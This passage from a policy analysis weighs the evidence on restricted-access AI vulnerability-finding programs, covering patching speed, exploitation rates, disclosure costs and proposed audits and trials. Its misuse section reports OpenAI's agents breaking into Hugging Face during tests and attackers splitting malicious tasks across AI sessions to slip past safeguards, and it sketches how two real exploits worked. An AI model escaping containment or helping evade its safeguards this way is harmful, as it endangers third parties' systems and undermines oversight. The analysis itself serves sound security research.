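IPinfo's account doesn't link PHP2Shell to a restricted model, but a fix for a flaw found with one has to reach users by the same route. Large organizations are also slow to patch. They took a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers were known to exploit and 107 days to fix others, according to research by the credit-rating company Moody's reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. Moody's published the report in October, but its data are from February, before Glasswing began, so they can't show whether restricted models have sped up patching. They would make a good baseline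 for a repeat of the study.

Moody's also found that in any given month of 2025, close to 40% of organizations had an open, exploited flaw that was more than 45 days old, according to SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows*.

Public bodies appear to be among the slowest to fix flaws. The security company Detectify found that its public-sector customers resolved 8.3% of their serious flaws within 90 days, against 46.2% for consumer goods companies (Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, 2026). Detectify's chief executive blames old equipment, divided ownership, slow procurement and systems that can't easily go offline. Using a model to find more flaws doesn't remove these obstacles, which matters for OpenAI's $1 billion scheme because it gives priority to state and local governments.

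Faster patching also has risks. IPinfo cites the US Director of National Intelligence, who said in November that patching had prevented some systems from coming back up during a days-long outage of the National Security Agency's internal network.

### From disclosure to attack

Estimates of when attackers exploit a flaw range from a week before disclosure to almost three months after it, largely because the estimates cover different flaws.

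The median time from CVE publication to exploitation was 80 days for the 495 flaws on VulnCheck's KEV list, down from 120 in 2025. Garrity's breakdown shows that 55 of them had CVEs more than four years old. The security company Rapid7 looked only at 43 high- and critical-severity flaws that attackers newly exploited in the third quarter of 2026 and found an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026).

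Google's Mandiant unit gives a mean of minus seven days for 2025, which Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* cites as a sign that patching can't keep up. A mean can be negative if attackers exploit some flaws long before anyone else knows about them. All three figures leave out the great majority of flaws, which have no known exploitation, so they don't predict what will happen to a typical flaw.

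In VulnCheck's data, the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. Successful early fixing could cause such a fall, because attackers should have fewer flaws unknown to others if defenders find more of them first. But the programs had barely started, and more attacks on old flaws would also lower the share. The number of CVEs that attackers exploited within a month of publication was about 200, similar to earlier years.

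### Two exploited flaws out of 442

By 9 November, two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic (0.45%) were on VulnCheck's known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) list. Announcing VulnCheck's annual review, Bettini (2026) wrote that attackers were known to have exploited about 1% of the vulnerabilities from 2025. For flaws found with any AI tool, Garrity put the figure in July at 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%.

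The difference between 0.45% and 1% is weak evidence that Anthropic's flaws are less useful to attackers. At a rate of 1%, four or five of the 442 flaws would be expected to be exploited, and chance alone would give two or fewer about 18% of the time. Most of the 442 are also recent, since VulnCheck added 316 of them after late July. In the first half of the year, 61% of exploited flaws were first exploited more than a month after publication, so more of the 442 will probably be added to the list of exploited flaws.

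VulnCheck also reports a ratio of 1.4% for the first half of 2026, but this is the number of newly exploited flaws, including old ones, divided by the number of new CVEs. That ratio implies about 35,000 new CVEs. Attackers exploited about 200 of these within a month, or a little under 0.6%, which is not far from Anthropic's 0.45%.

VulnCheck uses the two cases to ask whether Anthropic's findings are "actually useful to attackers". But the number of cases could be low either because users installed the fixes in time or because the flaws were trivial.

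Success more plausibly explains a low rate of exploitation in a browser that updates itself than in server software, where many machines stay unpatched for months and remain targets. A low rate in server software is therefore better evidence that the flaws were unattractive to attackers. The type of software also matters. A third of the flaws on VulnCheck's list for the first half of 2026 were in content management systems, which people use to run websites, while most of the first 40 CVEs credited to Anthropic were in Firefox. A fair test would compare the flaws credited to Anthropic with others of the same age and severity in the same products.

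Attackers are known to have exploited both flaws only after disclosure:

| | Ghost (CVE-2026-26980) | Rejetto HFS (CVE-2026-61500) |
|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Publishes websites | Shares files from a computer |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6, public | Claude, no version |
| Fix released | 19 February 2026 | July 2026 |
| First report of exploitation | 27 February | Early October |
| Known use | Over 700 compromised websites | A relay for attacks on other servers |

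Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic found the Ghost flaw with Opus 4.6 in 90 minutes, and the company reported it on 16 February, according to Dr. Web's *Ghost-CMS-Hack* (2026). The flaw let anyone read Ghost's database, including a key that gives administrator access. The fix came three days later. On 27 February, the security company SentinelOne warned of attacks, but many site owners still hadn't updated when a much larger campaign began, by 7 May at the latest (Xakep's *Уязвимость в Ghost CMS привела к взлому 700 сайтов и распространению ClickFix-атак*, 2026). The attackers added code to articles to show readers a fake security check that tricked them into installing malware.

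Dr. Web points out that one piece of the malware has a creation date of 16 February, the day of Anthropic's report. That doesn't show the attackers knew about the flaw then. A creation date is easy to fake, and the malware ran on readers' computers, so its makers could have built it before they had a way into Ghost.

According to TechRadar's *Ghost CMS flaw hijacked to target hundreds of websites with ClickFix attacks* (2026), more than 57,000 websites use Ghost, so the attackers compromised a little over 1% of them. The early fix may have protected many of the others. But perhaps no attacker would have noticed the flaw that year if Anthropic hadn't found it, in which case the discovery led to the attacks.

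The Rejetto HFS program signed its login cookies with a key from a weak random number generator, and it gave outsiders other numbers from the same generator when they tried to log in. An attacker could work out the key from a few of these numbers and forge an administrator's cookie. The public record of the flaw dates from 13 July (OSV's *CVE-2026-61500*, 2026). Twelve weeks later, *Exploitation Hits Rejetto HFS Vulnerability Discovered by AI* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers were using the flaw.

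In November, the security company GreyNoise linked the flaw to a group called GT13. ThreatRoundup's *CISA Gives Agencies Two Days to Fix the HFS Bug Behind GT13* (2026) reports that the group had taken over an HFS server and used it to relay attacks on Check Point servers that manage firewalls. One owner's delay in updating can therefore harm other organizations. CISA added the flaw to its own KEV list on 30 November, eight weeks after the first reports, as The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit Rejetto HFS to Target Check Point Servers* (2026) also notes. A count based on CISA's list would have been too low until then.

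Neither case is much evidence about verified access. A public model found the Ghost flaw before Glasswing existed. VulnCheck's *Rejetto HFS < 3.2.1 Session Forgery via Predictable Signing Key* credits the other flaw's discovery to a researcher at the security firm Horizon3.ai "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research", but doesn't give a model version. There seems to be no known case in which Anthropic's models found a flaw that attackers were already using.

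### What disclosure costs

Disclosure can expose people who have no patch to install, as with CVE-2026-98432, the Linux flaw that Anthropic reported and that Ubuntu and Red Hat had not fixed by 31 October. The flaw, which has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, is in the kernel code that accepts new network connections. An attacker could therefore use it remotely without logging in, whereas most kernel flaws are useful only to someone who can already run code on the machine.

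When a connection arrives with certain rarely used options, the flaw can cause the kernel to release the memory that holds them while another processor core is still reading it. An attacker who places data there at the right moment can influence what the kernel does next. A failed attempt only breaks that one connection, so the attacker can keep trying. Anthropic says Claude wrote a working exploit that takes full control of servers that accept multipath TCP, a way of sending one connection over several networks at once.

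Hackaday reports that the security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that accept such connections on the usual port for secure websites, though not all were necessarily vulnerable. He also saw scanning that seemed to be looking for this flaw, some of it through Russian VPNs, but Hackaday had seen no large-scale exploitation. Administrators without a patch could turn multipath TCP off or block the unusual options. Still, for at least two weeks attackers could study the fix while many users couldn't install it.

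Public AI tools have made studying a fix much faster. In May, a security team used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to turn a new patch for Drupal, a content management system, into a working attack in 51 minutes. In SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook*, a team member estimates that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days. The team had prepared before the patch came out, and a person had to help when Claude got stuck. A researcher told Axios for *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) that, in a case involving a real attacker, building an exploit took nine hours from disclosure.

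Withholding technical details after a patch therefore protects users less than it once did. Anthropic shortened its wait from 45 days to 30, which may matter little to skilled attackers who can work from the patch itself but could matter more to those who need a written explanation. Both waits are well short of the median time to patch an exploited flaw, which Moody's puts at 87 days.

A software maker that hosts its product for customers can avoid much of this exposure. The security firm Searchlight Cyber reported a critical flaw to the business software company ServiceNow on 1 April, and ServiceNow fixed the systems it hosts almost at once. On 13 July, more than three months later, it released patches for customers who run their own copies, and researchers confirmed attacks four days after that, according to SC Media's *Critical ServiceNow AI flaw exploited days after patch release*.

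### Do fixes use up the attackers' supply?

A fix prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used the same flaw. Fixes therefore have little effect on attackers if a program has so many flaws that attackers and defenders rarely find the same ones.

The classic estimates of this overlap come from two 2017 studies. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, studied more than 200 exploits for flaws that the exploits' owners had kept secret. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 reported vulnerabilities, mostly in browsers and phones, and estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent finders within a year.

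Neither study measured how often attackers find flaws that defenders have found. RAND could count a rediscovery only if the second finder disclosed it, so it missed attackers who kept quiet. Herr and his colleagues counted people who reported flaws, often in heavily searched software, where duplicate discoveries should be unusually common.

As a hypothetical, suppose defenders fix 1,000 flaws, and that attackers would have found the same ones at a steady 6% or 20% a year:

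| Flaws attackers would have found | At 6% a year | At 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 60 | 200 |
| Within five years | 266 | 672 |

In the first year, between 800 and 940 of the fixes would have made no difference to attackers. The benefit grows if the flaws would otherwise have stayed in the code for a long time. This is realistic, since RAND estimated that the secret flaws it studied lasted almost seven years on average.

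These numbers are an upper limit on the protection, because attackers don't use every flaw they find and not everyone installs the fixes. Publication also puts people who haven't updated at risk. If attackers exploit 1% of the 1,000 published flaws, they will use ten against those people. Ten is much less than 60 or 200, but those larger numbers are counts of flaws found, whether or not they are used in attacks.

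The true overlap today may be well above 20%, because attackers and defenders can now use similar models, which may search similar code. In OpenAI's October search of the Linux kernel, the overlap with other people's findings may have been as high as 43% within ten days. If overlap is that common, a fix is worth more than the old estimates imply, but it would be worth less if another defender was about to make it anyway.

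Even many fixes may not stop an attacker who needs only one flaw. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that an attacker could use, and the attacker has an independent 1% chance of finding each. The attacker is almost certain to find at least one. After defenders fix 900, the chance is still 63%, and after they fix 990, it is just under 10%. Most of the reduction in risk comes from fixing the last 100, which is why Mozilla's hope of finding every flaw in Firefox matters.

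Linux was far from that point in October, when most of the flaws found in OpenAI's run still had no fix. OpenAI warned that an ordinary account on an unpatched system should for now "be considered functionally equivalent to root access" for a well-resourced attacker. New code also adds flaws, so defenders have to find them faster than programmers introduce them.

### Misuse, leaks and accidents

The maintainers' hours spent on reports and any harm from the restricted models also count against the benefits. A dishonest user might get approved, or a criminal might steal an approved account. Publicly documented attacks of either kind are hard to find. The clearest known failures happened during the developers' own tests, like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Moody's describes failures to contain models at both OpenAI and Anthropic,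 and says there is no public record of criminals or spies running a comparable campaign at that scale.

This is mildly reassuring, but investigators may not be able to tell from a break-in which model the attacker used, and only the model's developer can check the logs. Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in 8% of the threat reports it tracked. Some attackers had split a malicious task across several AI sessions so that the safeguards wouldn't recognize it. Someone with a stolen account for a restricted model would have less need to do this.

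Attackers could take over an account with verified access by compromising the user's computer. On 29 October, attackers published a malicious version of Anthropic's official Claude Code extension in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor. The extension tried to give them a lasting remote connection to the user's machine. Hackaday reports that it was available for about 11 hours and that at most 5,000 users installed it. Hackaday doesn't say that any of them had access to a restricted model, but a defender's computer with such access would be a valuable target.

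Moody's lists limited access to the strongest models, along with high computing costs, among the reasons attackers haven't used them in large campaigns. It expects both barriers to be temporary.

### Why breach totals can't settle it

Counts of successful attacks are too noisy, and affected by too many other things, to show whether verified access has made anyone safer. Rapid7 counted 55 ransomware incidents against governments in the ten countries with the most reports in the third quarter of 2026, up from 48 in the second. Verified access expanded over the same months, but that doesn't show that it caused the rise. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a difference of seven or more about half the time. If the programs had prevented five attacks, nobody could have told from these figures.

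Many break-ins also don't depend on a new software flaw. Criminals can buy access instead. Of 63 posts that Rapid7 monitored on underground forums, 41 offered access to remote desktops or company networks, and 14 concerned exploits. If patches make vulnerabilities harder to find in one product, criminals can also switch to another, so attacks on the patched product may fall while the total stays the same.

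Comparing organizations with and without verified access would also be misleading. Those with access include large banks and technology companies, which attract more attacks and have more staff to detect them. Organizations without access still get some of the benefit, because anyone who uses Firefox or Linux can install the fixes. If the programs worked well for shared software, attacks might fall in both groups, and the comparison would show no effect.

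## Who checks the figures, and what independent data are missing?

Most public figures on verified access come from organizations that benefit when those figures look good, and outsiders can check only a few of the figures. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only Anthropic's open-source work.

The developers probably hold much of the missing information already, and the rest looks feasible to collect. For example, an outside body could estimate what share of Anthropic's candidates are real by reviewing about 1,070 of them. This would take less than two months at the pace Anthropic's triage firms worked between August and November.

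### What each source gains

| Source | Typical figures | Who could check them | What the source gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Users, candidates, patches, costs | Maintainers, for open-source flaws; otherwise an auditor with access to company records | Sales, and support for their access policies |
| Partners and customers | Flaws found, speed | An auditor with access to their records | Publicity, often for their own security products, and good relations with the developer |
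| Triage firms | Share of candidates that are real, severity | Maintainers or a second firm | Anthropic's business |
| Maintainers | Verdicts on reports | Anyone who can read the code | Fewer bad reports, and sometimes free tools |
| VulnCheck | CVEs, fixes, exploitation | Anyone, for its published list of CVEs | Attention for the vulnerability data it sells |
| Public agencies | Flaws confirmed in their reviews | Maintainers | Evidence that seeking access was worthwhile |

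Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more trust, although an incentive doesn't show that a figure is wrong. Anthropic lowered three of its own totals in November, and it describes the number of patches as a more reliable measure of impact than the number of true positives, even though the patch count is far lower. Stenberg had dismissed the hype around Mythos as marketing, so his later account of a serious curl flaw found by Anthropic's scanner is more convincing than the same account from Anthropic would be.

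The triage firms have a potential conflict of interest because Anthropic hires them to judge its own models' work. Anthropic acknowledges that a firm may sometimes wrongly confirm a finding, but it doesn't explain on its dashboard how it pays the firms. If a firm earned more for each flaw it confirmed, it would have a reason to confirm doubtful ones.

Generous reviewing would probably not change the main result much. If the firms accept every real flaw and half of the false findings, their 94.2% true positive rate corresponds to a real rate of 88.4%. If they accept only a tenth of the false findings, the real rate is 93.6%. Someone could test which is closer by secretly mixing 100 findings known to be false into the firms' queue and counting how many they confirm.

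VulnCheck is the most persistent outside checker, but it sells data that helps customers decide which flaws to fix first, and that data looks more valuable if AI is flooding the public record with unimportant flaws. Still, VulnCheck publishes its list of CVEs, and Cornelißen could test the company's November claims against Anthropic's dashboard within two days. He concluded that some of the criticism was sound and some was a misreading.

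VulnCheck has also added to the CVE total it compares Anthropic with. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributes part of this year's rise to VulnCheck and GitHub expanding their cataloguing and adding records for old flaws. But even if 10,000 of the year's 93,450 CVEs were such old flaws, removing them would raise Anthropic's share only from 0.47% to 0.53%.

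Public agencies don't sell security products, but they may depend on the developers. Kelley (2026) reported in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* that officials had considered having CISA use Mythos to scan federal networks. If CISA came to rely on a restricted model, it would know more about the model but judge it less independently.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

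Anthropic publishes more that outsiders can check, while OpenAI has been more open about costs.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Approved organizations | About 200 Glasswing partners announced; no count for the Cyber Verification Program | 2,000 organizations and workspaces |
| Active customers | No total | No total |
| Progress from finding to patch | Dashboard for open-source software | Totals for open-source work on the Daybreak page |
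| Record of each finding | 7,349 ledger entries, many still sealed | Apparently none |
| Results by model | Dashboard combines models | Named models for some individual projects |
| Computing cost | Apparently none for its open-source scan | $1.2 million for the Linux search |
| Rejected applicants and revoked access | No total | No total |

The ledger matters because people can find mistakes in it. Under the rules in Anthropic's guide to the dashboard, the company keeps a finding's identifier and dates visible once it has revealed them, and crosses out wrong advisory numbers instead of deleting them. OpenAI's Daybreak totals have no such record, so an outsider can't tell whether any of the 1,885 issues are duplicates.

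Even Anthropic's dashboard leaves out some of the company's own work. It covers only open-source software, while Anthropic's disclosure policy also covers flaws the company finds, with permission, in closed-source software.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) reports that the figures for the Linux search come from OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI also chose which search to publicize. A quarterly record of every large search would include those that found little.

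At present, a developer that publishes more exposes itself to more criticism. Requiring both companies to report the same statistics would remove that disadvantage.

### The case for keeping details private

The developers have good reasons to withhold some information. Describing an unpatched flaw could help an attacker use it. Naming a partner and the number of flaws in its product could attract attackers and break a promise of confidentiality. Partners might also stop sharing results if they expected publicity. A list of people with access to restricted models would help anyone trying to steal an account.

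These reasons apply much more to details than to totals. Anthropic's own dashboard, for example, gives the number of unpatched flaws without revealing where most of them are.

| Reasonable to keep private | Could be public |
|---|---|
| The location of an unpatched flaw | The number of unpatched flaws, by severity and age |
| A partner's name and its results | The number of partners reporting, with their median and combined results |
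| How much one customer uses a model | Active customers by tier and broad sector |
| How the developer detects misuse | Cases investigated, and accounts suspended or removed |

Some groups are so small that even a total could identify someone. If only two approved organizations test interbank payment systems, readers can learn a lot about both from a count for that sector. The developer could merge any group of fewer than ten members with a related group and publish the figures a quarter late.

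The most important totals to release are those for partners' private work. By June, Anthropic was saying that the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. An accounting firm or government auditor could inspect the partners' records under a confidentiality agreement and publish only how many of those flaws it confirmed and how many the partners had fixed.

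Outsiders also can't check the details until embargoes end. Anthropic's new shorter deadlines should help, but according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), they don't cover AI findings that no human has reviewed, for which Anthropic gave no deadline. This could affect a large share of its reports, since most of those counted in November had gone out without independent review.

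### A register of who uses the access

A public register would show how many organizations applied, how many the developer approved and how many used a restricted model in the past 30 days. It would break these counts down by tier and sector, and give the number of investigations and revocations. Without the activity figure, readers couldn't distinguish a program with 800 active customers out of 1,000 from one with 100 active customers out of 1,000.

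The developers should already have most of this data. In its April plan, OpenAI described identity checks, legal attestations, security commitments and monitoring for users of the more permissive models, as well as downgrading or removing access after abuse. To run such a system, a company has to record whom it approved and what happened to their accounts.

Anthropic and OpenAI would need to use the same definitions and count legal organizations instead of workspaces. They would also need to give an outside auditor the organizations' names so that the auditor could count companies enrolled in both programs only once.

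### Findings followed to an installed patch

Another missing record would track each finding from the model that produced it to the machines that need the fix. It should state the model and version, whether the model's safeguards were reduced, and who ran the search. The software's maintainer would decide whether the finding is a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or a mistake.

The figures should also separate findings by the month they were reported. Suppose a developer reports 500 flaws in January and 2,000 at the end of June, and maintainers always fix 60% of flaws within six months. In early July, the running total would be 300 fixes for 2,500 reports, or 12%. This rate looks poor only because most of the reports are new. Publishing the share of each month's reports fixed after 30, 90 and 180 days would avoid this problem.

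Outsiders can already check whether fixes have been installed in software that shows its version online. IPinfo, for example, checks PHP websites daily. Manufacturers of routers and other devices could publish the share of devices that have downloaded the fixed version from their update servers.

CVE records could help identify the model. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's vulnerability response branch, said in April that AI companies should be better represented in the CVE program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). As members, they could help agree on a standard way to credit a model.

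### A random sample of candidates

Anthropic's published true positive rate may not hold for the roughly 28,000 candidates it has neither reported nor sent for review. Reviewing a random sample of them would settle whether it does, if someone other than Anthropic drew the sample and paid the reviewers.

The number of candidates needed depends on the desired margin of error and on the true share that are real, *p*. For a margin of three percentage points at 95% confidence, it is:

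n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ 0.03²

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, in which 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. If 90% of candidates are real, *p* is 0.9 and the formula gives a sample of about 385. The required sample is largest, at about 1,070, if 50% are real. Nobody knows the true share in advance, so 1,070 is the safer choice. It would also be large enough to estimate the share of candidates that maintainers would accept as vulnerabilities. If that share were 11%, as in curl's batch, about 420 would be enough.

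These numbers are for a single estimate across all candidates. To compare three models with the same precision, the reviewers would need up to 1,070 candidates from each.

Reviewers could save time by choosing projects at random and checking several candidates in each, since they would have less unfamiliar code to learn. But candidates from one project tend to succeed or fail together, so each extra one adds less information. With ten candidates per project and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the sample would have to be 1.9 times as large, or about 2,030 candidates.

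Even 1,070 reviews would take about 4,300 hours at four hours each, or about 17,100 hours at two working days each. At $100 an hour, they would cost between $430,000 and $1.7 million. OpenAI spent $1.2 million on computing for its Linux search alone, so a government or a group of large software users could afford this.

The procedure should also prevent Anthropic from quietly removing weak candidates. Anthropic could number the whole list and publish a hash of it, as it does for individual findings, before the outside body draws the numbers. Two reviewers would then judge each candidate independently, without seeing Claude's severity rating, and a third would settle disagreements.

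### The same code for both kinds of model

To measure what restricted access adds, someone needs to run restricted and public models on the same code. The test should include neglected and well-tested projects, and use versions whose flaws were not public when either model was trained. Each model should have the same surrounding software and instructions, and should be run several times because results vary between runs.

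"Equal budgets" could mean equal money or equal computing, measured in tokens. If the restricted model costs five times as much per token, a team with a fixed sum can run the public model for five times as many tokens. The test could report both comparisons, since equal money is more useful to a defender deciding what to buy and equal tokens would show more about the models themselves.

A third group should use the restricted model with its ordinary safeguards on, if the developer can provide that version. This would separate the benefit of a more capable model from the benefit of fewer refusals.

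The judges should not know which model wrote a report. Since models have recognizable writing styles, someone would first have to put every report into a standard format. The main result would be the number of severe, distinct flaws that only the restricted model found, and the staff hours needed to confirm them.

The overlap would also allow a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. If one model finds 80 flaws, the other finds 50, and 40 are found by both, the usual estimate of the total is 80 × 50 ÷ 40, or 100. Together the models found 90 distinct flaws, so about ten remain. This calculation assumes that the models search independently, but they probably find the same easy flaws and miss the same difficult ones, so the true number left would be higher.

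### Comparing early and late entrants

Reported vulnerabilities have been rising almost everywhere, so a before-and-after study of a single company would wrongly attribute to verified access any part of the rise that would have happened anyway. Google's threat intelligence group counted 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to The Indian Express. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organizations in June, around 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

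Glasswing's staggered expansion offers a way around this. Researchers could compare how much the April and June groups changed between early spring and May, when the June group was still waiting for access. If the April group went from fixing 20 severe flaws a month to 50 while the waiting group went from 20 to 30, the estimated effect would be:

(50 − 20) − (30 − 20) = 20 extra fixes a month

Economists call this a difference-in-differences study. It assumes that without the model, both groups would have changed by the same amount, but they don't have to be equally good at security. Researchers could test that assumption by checking whether the groups had changed by similar amounts during the previous year.

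There are good reasons to doubt that assumption here. The June group brought in more utilities and healthcare organizations, whereas a large software company among the first partners might have increased its security spending in April even without Mythos Preview. Some of the waiting organizations may also have improved because they used public models or installed patches from the first partners, which would make the model's effect look smaller than it was.

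The clean comparison also covers only about eight weeks, from 7 April to 2 June, which is too short to tell a lasting gain from the results of a first search.

Future applicants may offer a better comparison. Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access are running late, so researchers could compare some approved firms with similar firms still waiting. Both groups wanted access enough to apply. The comparison is fair only if the order of approval depends on chance or the application date. If Anthropic approves the strongest firms first, the comparison would make the program look more effective than it is.

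Researchers could pay professional testers to attack each organization's systems for 40 hours before it joins a verified access program, and for another 40 hours six months later. If the testers found fewer ways in, or took longer to find them, that would be much better evidence of improved security than an increase in the number of flaws found.

### Drawing lots for credits

A lottery gives a stronger comparison because chance decides who gets access. OpenAI could run one in both its $1 billion scheme and its MS-ISAC pilot for public bodies. Places for training and hands-on help are probably scarce, though the credits may not be, since many small utilities will struggle to spend them. OpenAI could draw lots for the next places and let those who miss out join six months later.

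The study should compare everyone who won with everyone who lost, including winners who never log in. Leaving out inactive winners would bias the results in the program's favor, because the winners who find time to use a new tool may already have better-run security teams.

Several things could still distort the result. Two water utilities may use the same supplier, so a flaw reported by a winner could lead to a patch that also protects a loser, making the effect look smaller. OpenAI could reduce this by drawing lots among groups of utilities that share a supplier. Losers might also join Anthropic's program, or winners might report more incidents because they have learned to detect them.

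OpenAI's offer combines credits with training and support, so an ordinary lottery would measure the effect of the whole package. To isolate the effect of the restricted model, OpenAI could give everyone the training and the same amount of credit but let only the winners spend it on a restricted model.

Whether the study is practical depends largely on which outcome it measures. The hypothetical examples below show how many organizations the study would need in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

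| Outcome | Without access | With access | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization fixes every known exploited flaw within 30 days | 40% | 50% | About 390 |
| Same outcome, but only half the winners use the access | 40% | 45% | About 1,530 |
| Organization suffers a serious breach within six months | 2.0% | 1.5% | About 10,800 |

Neither company's program is large enough yet for a trial that counts breaches. MS-ISAC, which serves thousands of public bodies, could be large enough for a trial that measures how quickly organizations remove flaws on a KEV list. Outside scanners could collect some of the data from internet-facing systems in the same way for winners and losers, so the result wouldn't depend only on utilities' own reports.

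Raw CVE counts would be a poor outcome measure for either design. A fall in published vulnerabilities often means people were on holiday or sick, according to Help Net Security's June article, which draws on a forecast by FIRST, an association of security teams.

### Who could collect the data?

Current plans and rules mostly cover sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities, and include little about measuring whether access works. In its April plan, OpenAI asks the government to lead a real-time hub for threat information but doesn't propose publishing the program's results. In May, Anthropic promised that its dashboard would track progress over time. That is useful, but Anthropic chooses what the dashboard includes.

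The nearest thing the United States has to a common collector is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House (2026) launched in July. It is supposed to coordinate scanning so that groups don't duplicate each other's work, under the White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. If Anthropic, OpenAI and others all sent it their findings, it could count how often they found the same flaw, which no developer can do alone.

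Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and the program mainly coordinates repairs without ordering companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At launch, the administration had not specified how it would protect sensitive data or which agency would run daily operations. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm's overview from September, lists the Treasury first among the agencies that manage the program. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown, though the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. The executive order behind the program also tells agencies to help hospitals, banks and utilities get advanced models where appropriate, so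 the government would be judging a policy it promotes.

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting in their products, as well as severe security incidents. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* summary, a manufacturer must send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.

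The reports go to a national response team and normally to ENISA, which runs the reporting platform. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists fields for the CVE, the severity, the type of exploit and the attacker, but mentions none for how the flaw was first found. ENISA could add an optional field for this, including whether the finder used AI and, if so, which model.

Even then, the data would mostly describe defensive failures, because a manufacturer that uses a restricted model to find a flaw and fixes it before any attack has nothing to report. ENISA plans to accept voluntary reports later, including reports of "near misses that could have resulted in an incident". These would come closest to recording prevented attacks, but the companies that volunteer them may not be typical.

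The reporting duty began five months after Glasswing, and manufacturers don't have to report exploitation they already knew about, so there is no earlier period for comparison. Organizations that support open-source projects ("stewards" in the law) don't have to report until 11 December 2027. ENISA's first trend report may not appear until September 2028.

The UK's AI Security Institute would be better suited to comparing restricted and public models on the same code. It already tests both developers' models and does not sell security products, although it needs the developers' cooperation to test models the public can't use. A controlled test would still not show what happens in real organizations. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the institute's researchers, after testing Mythos Preview in a simulation, said they could not be sure whether it would succeed against well-defended systems.

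Cyber insurers could help with the last step because they see what attacks cost their customers. An insurer could ask at each renewal whether a customer uses a restricted model, then compare later claims with those from similar customers. It would have a commercial reason to measure the benefit accurately, since overestimating it would lead the insurer to charge too little. But well-run companies may be more likely to adopt the models, which could skew the comparison, and serious claims are rare, so several insurers would probably have to pool their data. They may be reluctant, because an insurer that learns first which defenses work can set better prices than its competitors.
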